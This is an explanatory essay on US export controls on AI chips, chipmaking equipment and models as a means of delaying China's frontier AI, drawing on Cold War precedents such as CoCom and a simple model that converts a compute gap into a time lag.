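# Export controls as a way to delay a rival's frontier AI and slow its spread

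## What the controls cover and how they reached their present form

Export controls are government rules on what companies may send abroad and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by restricting exports of the specialised chips used to build and run AI models and of the machines that make those chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. In June 2026 the department also briefly applied export controls to AI models themselves.

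China has its own AI developers and chip industry, and its companies have found several ways to access American technology despite the rules. The controls may therefore only delay the point when Chinese developers match American ones. Much of the debate about the policy is over how long that delay is and whether it justifies the policy's drawbacks.

### Compute and where it comes from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Such models consist mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the developer runs a vast quantity of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it again.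 Some developers, including several of the leading Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

Training and inference both use up compute, which in practice means AI chips and the time they run. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data then needs

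6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% of that in practice. Sixteen thousand such chips would finish the training run in about 65 days, and four thousand would take about 260. Up to a point, then, a developer with fewer chips can still train the same model, but it takes longer.

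Inference takes much less computation per token than training, about two operations per weight. But a popular service produces tokens for millions of people, and models that reason at length before answering produce many for each question. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better training methods. A shortage of compute limits all of this work, so a developer has to choose which part to cut back.

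The chips depend on a few suppliers. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for video games but also suit the arithmetic of AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all the most advanced chips. Its best production lines need lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of this memory, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. American and Japanese companies supply many of the other machines in the factories.

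The supply chain has so few suppliers that a buyer refused by one may have no other to try, which gives the US government unusual leverage. The small number of suppliers also means that the policy needs companies and governments in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to cooperate, willingly or not.

### Chips, equipment, remote access and models

A government can intervene at four points to slow a rival's AI. Controls at these points differ a good deal in how soon their effects appear and how people get around them.

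Controls on finished chips act quickly, because a developer that cannot buy this year's processors is held back within a year or so. They do not affect the chips it already has, and chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. BIS grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is processing. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800. The later H200 has the same score because it uses the same processor, with more and faster memory.

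Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly, because they limit what a rival's own factories can produce some years later. Their effect may last longer, since learning to build a lithography machine is harder than finding someone to sell processors. Machines already installed keep running, but they need spare parts and servicing, which a government can also restrict.

Remote access means renting the use of chips that stay in a data centre in another country, so only data crosses the border. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, as saying that Nvidia processors could sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The rules already required the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company to have a licence to acquire chips, even outside China. But they did not cover renting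 capacity from somebody else's data centre, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Standard's article therefore simplifies slightly when it attributes the gap to rules that covered where a chip went and not who used it.

Controls on models can apply to the weights, a file that someone might send or sell abroad, or to access, meaning permission to query a model that stays on its developer's servers. A developer protects weights by securing its computers, but to limit access it must know who its users are. Neither kind of control can recall weights that a developer has already published.

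### How a US licence works, and why it reaches goods made abroad

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of items defined by technical description. Whether a shipment of a listed item needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A second list, the Entity List, names companies and institutions that suppliers need a licence to ship to, even for many ordinary goods. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, without changing the published rules. The June 2026 action on AI models took that form, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

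An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The policy also affects how many exporters apply. BIS moved one class of chips from the stricter policy to the looser one in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

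Most AI chips never pass through the United States, so a control on shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad using specified American technology or software, or in a factory that contains American equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories rely on these. In October 2023, BIS added 13 entities to the Entity List, consisting of two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) then needed a BIS licence to send them chips. This applied to foundries in Taiwan as well as in Arizona. Foreign firms comply largely because they depend on American suppliers. A foundry that defied BIS would risk losing tools and software it cannot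 replace.

### From equipment limits to rules on data centres

The restrictions began with equipment. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory-chip maker, on the Entity List, which cut it off from American chipmaking tools. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government declined to renew the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. At that stage the restrictions targeted particular companies and one particular machine, and no general rule covered AI chips.

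On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the change of aim in a speech to a technology summit in Washington. He described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said that this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a ...". He also pointed to that year's restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent transfers.

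The two aims lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, the limit on what a rival may buy rises as technology improves, so the gap stays about the same. If the government wants the largest possible lead, it can keep the limit fixed, so the gap widens with each new generation of chips. Sullivan did not say how large a lead was possible or what the country should do with it. He was also referring to a lead in chips, which is not the same as a lead in AI models.

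Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first general rule. It required a licence to send China advanced AI chips or computers containing them. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800, just under the A100's score, and whose links to other chips met a minimum speed. It did not provide for raising these limits over time. The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that produced logic chips at roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above stated levels, and it barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. BIS would presumptively deny licences for Chinese-owned plants and review applications for foreign companies' plants in China case by case.

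Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market with links slow enough to fall just within the limit. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the link-speed test with tests of total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of chip area. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on equipment. The chip rule, which took effect on 16 November 2023 according to the National Law Review, also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls during 2023. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list.

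Up to then the policy had been about China and the routes to it. The "AI diffusion" rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was about the whole world. Its purpose, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises it, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that would accept safety and security conditions. It sorted countries into three tiers:

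- Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could import chips almost without limit.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial.
- Most of the world fell in between. Each of these countries had a ceiling of 790 million TPP in total up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though small orders did not count towards it and data-centre operators that met security conditions could go beyond it.

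The rule also created the first general control on model weights. This control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as in the training run in the example above, but not to open-weight models.

Most of the diffusion rule never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but earlier that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The text remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure which parts, some of which restated older guidance, still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. This removed both the tiers and the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

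Three further decisions complete the present arrangement. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* recounts that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to license sales of the H200 to China. Nvidia was by then selling a newer generation of chips, so the decision looks more like the old sliding scale than Sullivan's largest possible lead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department had lifted the order by 1 July, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*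 (2026) describes the third decision, a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents out more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

That last rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and its legal basis may change. Nvidia, which has a commercial stake, said on 30 November that it was applying the rule worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to give it explicit backing in statute, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry complained of a "technological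 iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, which also reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

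## Delay, denial and slower diffusion: three aims and one argument

Governments that restrict exports of AI technology may want to deny a rival a capability altogether, to delay the rival in getting it, or to slow its spread to the rest of the world. Officials do not always say which of these aims they have. The difference matters because a single event, such as a Chinese company releasing a strong model, can defeat one aim without affecting the others.

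Denial means keeping a capability from a rival for as long as it matters, which is rarely forever. Suppose an AI system can find flaws in widely used software, and software companies need three years to repair them. A control that keeps such a system from a rival for four years has denied the rival that capability, even if the rival builds the same system in year five. If the repairs take six years, the same control has only delayed the rival.

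Delay is the extra time a rival takes to reach a given capability because of the control. A delayed rival can still get there, so its eventual success is not evidence that the control caused no delay. Evidence that the rival would have taken just as long without the control would count against a claim of delay, but it is hard to find because nobody can observe what would have happened.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other states, firms and individuals. A control slows diffusion if fewer of them have the capability at a given date than would otherwise have had it. A control can delay one rival state without slowing the spread to anyone else. For example, a ban on selling chips to China does not stop a criminal group in a third country from downloading an open-weight model made in California. But if the delayed state's companies are the ones that publish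 their weights, the control also delays everyone who relies on those weights.

American policy has mixed these aims for decades. A Heritage Foundation paper of the 1980s called for preserving the West's lead time "by slowing down, if not stopping altogether" the transfer of sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc, which covers both delay and denial. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, from 1987, used the vaguer verb "impede". More recently, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, which implies delay but doesn't specify how long, and the AI diffusion rule was meant mainly to slow diffusion.

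### Telling a lag from a delay

A lag is the observed time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Lags don't measure what the controls achieved, although journalists and officials often cite them as if they did. Suppose an American developer reaches some capability in January and a Chinese developer reaches it in October of the same year. The lag is nine months, but how much of it the controls caused depends on when the Chinese developer would have reached the capability without them.

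| Arrival without controls | Arrival with controls | Lag | Delay the controls caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | October | 9 months | None |
| June | October | 9 months | 4 months |
| The following January | October | 9 months | Minus 3 months |

In the last row, the controls helped the rival, perhaps by pushing it to adopt more efficient training methods it would otherwise have neglected.

A lag can shrink even while a control is working. If Chinese developers were 18 months behind when the controls began and 9 months behind two years later, the lag would have halved. But if they would have been only 3 months behind without the controls, the controls would still have delayed them by six months.

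Controls may also change the leader's own progress, for instance by depriving its chip companies of revenue that they would have spent on research. The full relation is

observed lag = lag without controls + follower's delay − leader's delay.

If a control sets the follower back by six months and the leader by two, the lag grows by only four months. If the control did not affect the leader's progress, and the follower would not have overtaken the leader without it, the lag is a rough upper limit on the delay, which can be much shorter.

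### Eight possible worlds

How much a delay is worth and how easily a rival can avoid it depend on disputed facts about AI. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had earlier built AI systems for the US government, sort these disputes into three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long period with uneven abilities? Will it be easy or hard for others to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to adopt and imitate what others invent? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest a strategy for each.

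| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Advice that bears on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Keep weights, compute and key talent secure |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Depends on why catching up is easy |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to block others or to build defences |
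| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, but do not hinder sales of American systems abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Give partners access, but keep critical elements at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Expect less from controls, which may even hurt American systems' spread abroad |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

In their advice for World 3, Sullivan and Feldman distinguish between two reasons why catching up might be easy. They argue that American chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China developed a workable set of chips and supporting technology of its own. If catching up were easy for another reason, such as theft, the spread of new methods, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), the case for the controls would be weaker than in other worlds, but they would still delay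 China and slow diffusion.

They do not explain why the reason should matter so much, but the logic is fairly clear. A rival with enough chips of its own no longer has a shortage for the controls to exploit. Copying a model can make up for a shortage of compute in one task, but the rival is still short of the chips it needs to train on the outputs it has collected, serve its own customers and run the experiments that might put it ahead.

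"Essentially useless" seems too strong for the intermediate cases, which are the likely ones. A country might make adequate chips but too few of them, and every foreign chip it failed to get would still be a loss. Sullivan and Feldman do say that each of their axes is a spectrum.

Another difficulty is that export controls partly determine the answer to one of the three questions, how easily a rival can catch up. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the United States can make catching up harder or easier by tightening or loosening its controls. An analyst who sees a rival catching up quickly therefore cannot conclude that controls make no difference, since weak enforcement may be the reason. Sullivan also helped to launch the controls, so his reputation is tied to how people judge them, but his position in 2026 is more guarded than in his 2022 speech. The framework asks policymakers to choose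 the world they think most likely, then check which policies would still make sense if they were wrong. Chip controls do fairly well on that test in Worlds 1 and 5, less well in World 3 and poorly in World 7.

### The case for delay in five premises

The framework shows where the debate depends on assumptions about the future, but it does not lay out the five steps from a restricted chip to a worthwhile delay.

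1. Compute limits capability, so a developer with less of it gets weaker models, or gets the same models later. Critics reply that better training methods and better data can take the place of chips.
2. Controls cut the compute that the rival actually has. The obvious objection is that the rival can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy the kinds that Washington still licenses or make its own.
3. No other channel makes up the loss. But a rival can train on the outputs of the leader's models, steal weights or build on what other people publish.
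4. The capability therefore arrives later. Against this, the compute needed to reach any fixed capability falls each year, so a rival with fewer chips may arrive only slightly behind schedule.
5. The time gained is worth more than it costs. Sceptics doubt that the leader will do anything useful with the time, and point out that meanwhile it loses sales, annoys its allies and gives the rival a reason to build up its own chip industry.

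Sullivan and Feldman's point about World 3 fits neatly here. Home-made chips undermine the second premise, and copying undermines the third.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation is probably too harsh on the argument, because most of the premises are matters of degree, so a partial failure shortens the delay without eliminating it. If smugglers replace a tenth of the chips that the controls keep out, the rival still lacks the other nine tenths. The last premise is different, because a real delay can still not be worthwhile, and a short one can be worthwhile if it comes at the right moment.

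An advocate of denial needs much stronger versions of the second and third premises. Every channel has to stay closed for as long as the capability matters, and a single stolen copy of the weights may defeat the policy. An advocate of slower diffusion has to extend all the premises to many countries and groups, some of which only want to run a model, not train one.

The first premise has influential backers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to continue to hold. Scaling laws are observed patterns in which models improve at a predictable rate as developers increase model size, data and compute. The laboratories use that expectation to raise money, so their leaders' confidence is not independent evidence for it.

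### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

The West restricted a rival's computing for much longer during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep goods and technology of military value from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a list of strategic items and controlled their export to communist countries. Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer sold to those countries needed the US Commerce Department's explicit approval.

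The embargo seems to have kept large machines out. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged it "effective beyond reasonable expectations" for high-performance computers in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They knew of few cases in which a country of concern had covertly acquired and used a Western one. This supports the second premise, but whether the lack of these machines also delayed Soviet capabilities is a separate question.

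The Soviet Union was certainly behind in computing. During the Carter administration, *Time* reported that Western experts put the lag at three to ten years and did not think it was closing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), now partly declassified, compared the dates on which each side first delivered equivalent civilian products. It put the American lead at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and minicomputers, seven to eight in mainframes and about ten in high-performance disks. Counting the quantity and quality of production would have added several more years. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. The agency thought the gap would widen slightly over the rest of the decade.

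The CIA also listed the causes, and the embargo is not among them. The list includes a planned economy that could not adjust when a design changed, secrecy that kept institutes from learning of each other's work, and managers with production quotas to meet and little reason to take risks. Design institutes produced machines that factories could not build. Officials worried that computers would weaken the state's control of information.

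The embargo did hold the Soviet Union back to some extent, judging by what the same analysts expected. They expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on acquiring Western and Japanese hardware and software, legally or illegally, and thought that foreign factories or detailed production know-how could narrow particular gaps at least temporarily.

One of the CIA's examples suggests why better access might have helped less than expected. In the 1970s a Japanese firm built the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which suited military computers because it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976, with enough documentation for the Soviets to build more like it, and ended its own production of the memory that year. The plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced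 fewer than eight million, under 5% of its rated output for that period. The analysts blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology imports, found that the Soviets also had a poor record of learning from imports in the backward industries that received most of them, for reasons deeply rooted in the country's political and economic structure.

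Goodman, Levin and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists writing after the Cold War, blame cumbersome institutions and a weak chip industry for most of the Soviet lag (*High-Performance Computing*, 1994). They add that security policies on both sides forced Soviet designers to work largely on their own. Soviet rules also limited the use of Western parts. Soviet scientists put great effort into better algorithms to compensate for slow machines, and the Russian co-authors thought this had worked very well for high-priority tasks. Part of the lag predated the embargo's effects and had little to do with it. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* reports that Soviet leaders began to seriously reassess the value of computers only in the late 1950s.

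None of these sources estimates how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. If the Soviet Union would not have overtaken the United States in an open market, the embargo delayed it by at most the whole lag, which was three to ten years depending on the technology. The delay was probably considerably shorter, because the domestic causes of the lag would have remained without the embargo. The available evidence does not seem to support a more precise estimate.

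According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Defense Department studies from the period estimated that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it could get the technology the controls denied it, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the gain. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times those of the first, so the department seems to have multiplied one estimate by a fixed factor. It also helped run the controls and had an interest in showing that they worked.

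The lag hurt some Soviet programmes more than others. The CIA believed that the country had enough computers for high-priority military projects that needed only a few. Soviet engineers put three computers on each intercontinental missile, where the Americans used one. Single computers had failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard system. Missile defence and real-time command systems were harder because they needed very fast machines, and the analysts thought the shortage had prevented, delayed or weakened that work. A state short of computing can protect its most important projects by giving up others, so the lag in ordinary products may be a poor guide to the delay in the capability that an adversary fears most.

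The comparison with the Soviet Union is uncertain because China's circumstances are different. Several items on the CIA's list, such as the fear of computers and the lack of any reward for innovation, don't seem to fit Chinese AI companies. If a rival's own institutions hold it back less, lifting an embargo would help it more, so the embargo may cause a larger share of the remaining lag. But such a rival is also better able to find substitutes.

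### Know-how ahead of finished goods

The Yerevan factory was the sort of export that most worried the Pentagon's advisers at the time. In 1974 and 1975 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, studied how technology reached communist countries in four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how was vital and that everything else was secondary.

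The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Complete factories, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training ranked highest. Consulting, engineering documents and production equipment sold with instruction came next, and the same equipment without instruction ranked lower. Finished products sold without operating and maintenance data were near the bottom, along with sales brochures and trade exhibits. Buyers learned more when suppliers taught them more actively. The task force thought a buyer could rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. It also warned that releasing know-how is irreversible, because the recipient can keep building on what it has learned.

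The task force admitted that its ranking was somewhat arbitrary, though the four industry subcommittees had agreed closely. Most subcommittee members came from companies that sold such products abroad, so a recommendation to relax controls on product sales suited them. But they also recommended tighter limits on licences and joint ventures, which could earn companies money too. The task force ranked complete factories highest, provided that the recipient had clear goals, competent people and adequate supporting industry, and it believed that the Soviet Union met that condition. The Yerevan plant's first 18 months are more awkward evidence for the task force, because they suggest that the Soviet Union did not always meet it.

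The Bucy report was also unusually clear about delay. It described the purpose of export controls as protecting American "lead time", which it called "extremely perishable". A country that is behind narrows the gap through its own work and the general spread of knowledge, while the leader has to find its way without help. The task force therefore expected the gap to close, whatever the controls did, when both countries were improving the same technology by small steps. In such cases, it thought officials should compare the buyer's immediate gain from an export with what the buyer would eventually have achieved without it. Delay is defined by essentially the same comparison between a world with the transfer and one without it. Where an American advance was a conceptual jump, such as a new way of making something, the report favoured refusing to export any of its key elements, because few people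 would understand the advance at first and the owner would know that it was worth protecting.

The task force based its ranking on what a buyer could learn from a product, but it advised judging product sales by the capability that the product gives its user. That standard makes a stronger case than the ranking does for controlling AI chips, which are finished goods. A Chinese developer buys them to train and run models, rather than to find out how Nvidia made them, and can use them for that from the first day. Chipmaking machines fit the report's category of "keystone" equipment, the unique item that completes a production line whose other parts are easy to get. The 2022 rule against Americans helping advanced Chinese chip factories restricts know-how directly. Knowledge of how to train models is harder to place in the ranking, since much of it moves through published papers and people who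 change jobs, without any exporter having to apply for a licence.

Software was already a problem for export controls in the 1980s. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to copy an American microprocessor, but that even a novice could duplicate a program at once after obtaining a single copy. Model weights can also be duplicated at once. A thief who takes them does not need the teaching that the Bucy report considered so important, but still needs chips to run the model.

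### Supercomputers and the shrinking window

The main difficulty for the controls in the 1980s was how fast computers improved. Manufacturers in many countries were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers looked easier to control because only American and Japanese companies made them in any number. From 1984 the two governments jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list of named machines with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and in early 1994 they raised it to 1,500 Mtops.

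The thresholds kept falling behind computer performance. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed thresholds as obsolete. The rules treated makers of ordinary engineering workstations as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited one such firm, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations had passed it.

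Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wrote their 1995 study to give the choice of a threshold a firmer basis. They began with three premises: some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. If either of the first two is false, there is no reason to have the policy, and if the last is false, the policy cannot work. Unlike the five premises behind the case for delay, these three are about whether a government can deny a particular use, and they leave out the value of time.

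The study then turned the premises into two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the controls, either because it makes the machine itself or because Western companies sell so many that no one can track them. The upper bound comes from dangerous uses. Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did such work for the smallest computer on which they could do it usefully, and looked up its rating. If U is the lower bound and A is the least demanding dangerous use that still needs more than U, a threshold T is defensible only when

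U < T ≤ A.

A threshold below U covers machines that the government cannot control, which burdens exporters and undermines the policy's credibility. A threshold above A lets through machines good enough for the use the policy is meant to prevent. If no dangerous use needs more than U, no threshold is defensible.

For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Uses in weapons research and development began to cluster at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The existing threshold of 1,500 was therefore much too low, and a figure between 5,000 and 7,000 was defensible. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study supplied much of the basis for changes that Clinton announced in October 1995.

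But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By those figures, the controls would stop working for the first cluster within about two years and, if the rise was steady, for the second in about 1998. The window could reopen if new uses appeared that needed more computing power. Existing uses would need less as algorithms improved. For this reason the study recommended a review at least every twelve months.

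Even this attempt to set a limit for denial depends on delay. The authors called a machine uncontrollable once a buyer needed little extra time, money and effort to get around the rules. They also considered it a benefit in itself if adversaries faced more cost, delay and uncertainty than Americans did in acquiring technology. They hoped to achieve this partly without export controls, by giving American users early access to new machines and preserving their experience.

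The fixed threshold of 2022 is the kind that the 1995 study advised against, but the same rule is hard to apply strictly to AI chips. The rule rates individual machines, and AI developers use thousands of chips together. Goodman and colleagues foresaw that computers built from ordinary, uncontrollable parts could one day close the gap between the best machine a rival could get and the best machine in existence. The most advanced AI chips are not ordinary parts in that sense, because they come from very few suppliers. Still, a rival can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the lower bound has to describe its total compute as well as its best chip. The upper bound is harder to find because it requires a list of dangerous uses of AI and the least compute that each one needs, and those amounts fall as training methods improve.

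## How a compute gap becomes a time gap

The case for delay assumes that a developer with less compute gets weaker models, or gets the same models later. If so, a shortage of chips should delay a developer by some number of months, which we can roughly estimate with a simple mathematical model.

### A formula for the lag

The model assumes that what a developer can build depends only on its effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. It also assumes that the leader's and the follower's compute both grow by a factor of *a* each year, and that both use the same methods, whose efficiency grows by a factor of *b* each year. The compute needed to reach any fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of *b* each year. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data.

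Suppose the leader trains a model today with an amount of compute C. The follower has only C/R, where R is the compute gap. After *t* years, the same model takes only C/bᵗ to train, and the follower's compute has grown to (C/R) × aᵗ. The follower can train the model once these two amounts are equal, which happens when (ab)ᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = ln R / ln(ab).

If a = 2.5 and b = 3, the follower's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A 5.3-fold gap produces a lag of ln 5.3 / ln 7.5 = 0.83 years, or about 10 months. An 11-fold gap produces a lag of about 14 months. A 24-month lag would require a gap of 7.5², or about 56-fold.

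The lag rises slowly as the compute gap widens because the follower's effective compute grows 7.5-fold each year. If the gap doubles, the follower has to double its effective compute one more time, which takes ln 2 / ln 7.5 = 0.34 years, or about four months, whether the gap goes from 2x to 4x or from 20x to 40x. So a control that halves a rival's compute adds about four months of delay, and halving what remains adds another four, although the second cut removes only half as many chips. For the same reason, a smuggled shipment of a given size undoes more of the delay when the rival has few other chips.

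The same rule can be used to estimate how much of the lag controls cause. If the compute gap would have been 2.65x without controls and is 5.3x with them, the controls have doubled the gap and account for about four of the 10 months of lag, and the other six would have existed anyway.

### The gap between American and Chinese compute

The figure of 5.3 is the ratio of the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power (74%) to China's (14%), as given in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), published for the Federal Reserve. Haag's data ran to July 2025 and covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity. He also warned that the Chinese figures were unreliable. Smuggling may have given China more computing power than the data include, but Chinese outlets reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle. *Trends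 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives almost the same shares, 75% and 15%, but it probably uses the same underlying data, so it adds little confirmation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published a newer estimate. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The US share is about 7 times China's, which is equivalent to a lead of roughly 12 months at the same growth rates.

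The estimated lag depends on which chips analysts count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a separate dataset, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all Chinese compute by the end of 2025. If so, including them would multiply the recorded total by 1.5 and shorten the estimated lag by more than two months. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would shorten it further.

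National totals are also an imperfect guide to how much compute a single developer can use, because much of the world's AI compute is used for search engines, advertising and other services rather than by frontier laboratories. Comparing individual sites gives a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That 14-fold gap would mean a lag of about 16 months. But a developer can spread training over several sites, and a government can direct scarce chips to its best laboratory. If the leading Chinese developer had twice the share of its country's compute that its American competitor had, the gap between the two companies would be half the national gap.

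### How fast methods improve

The value b = 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher.

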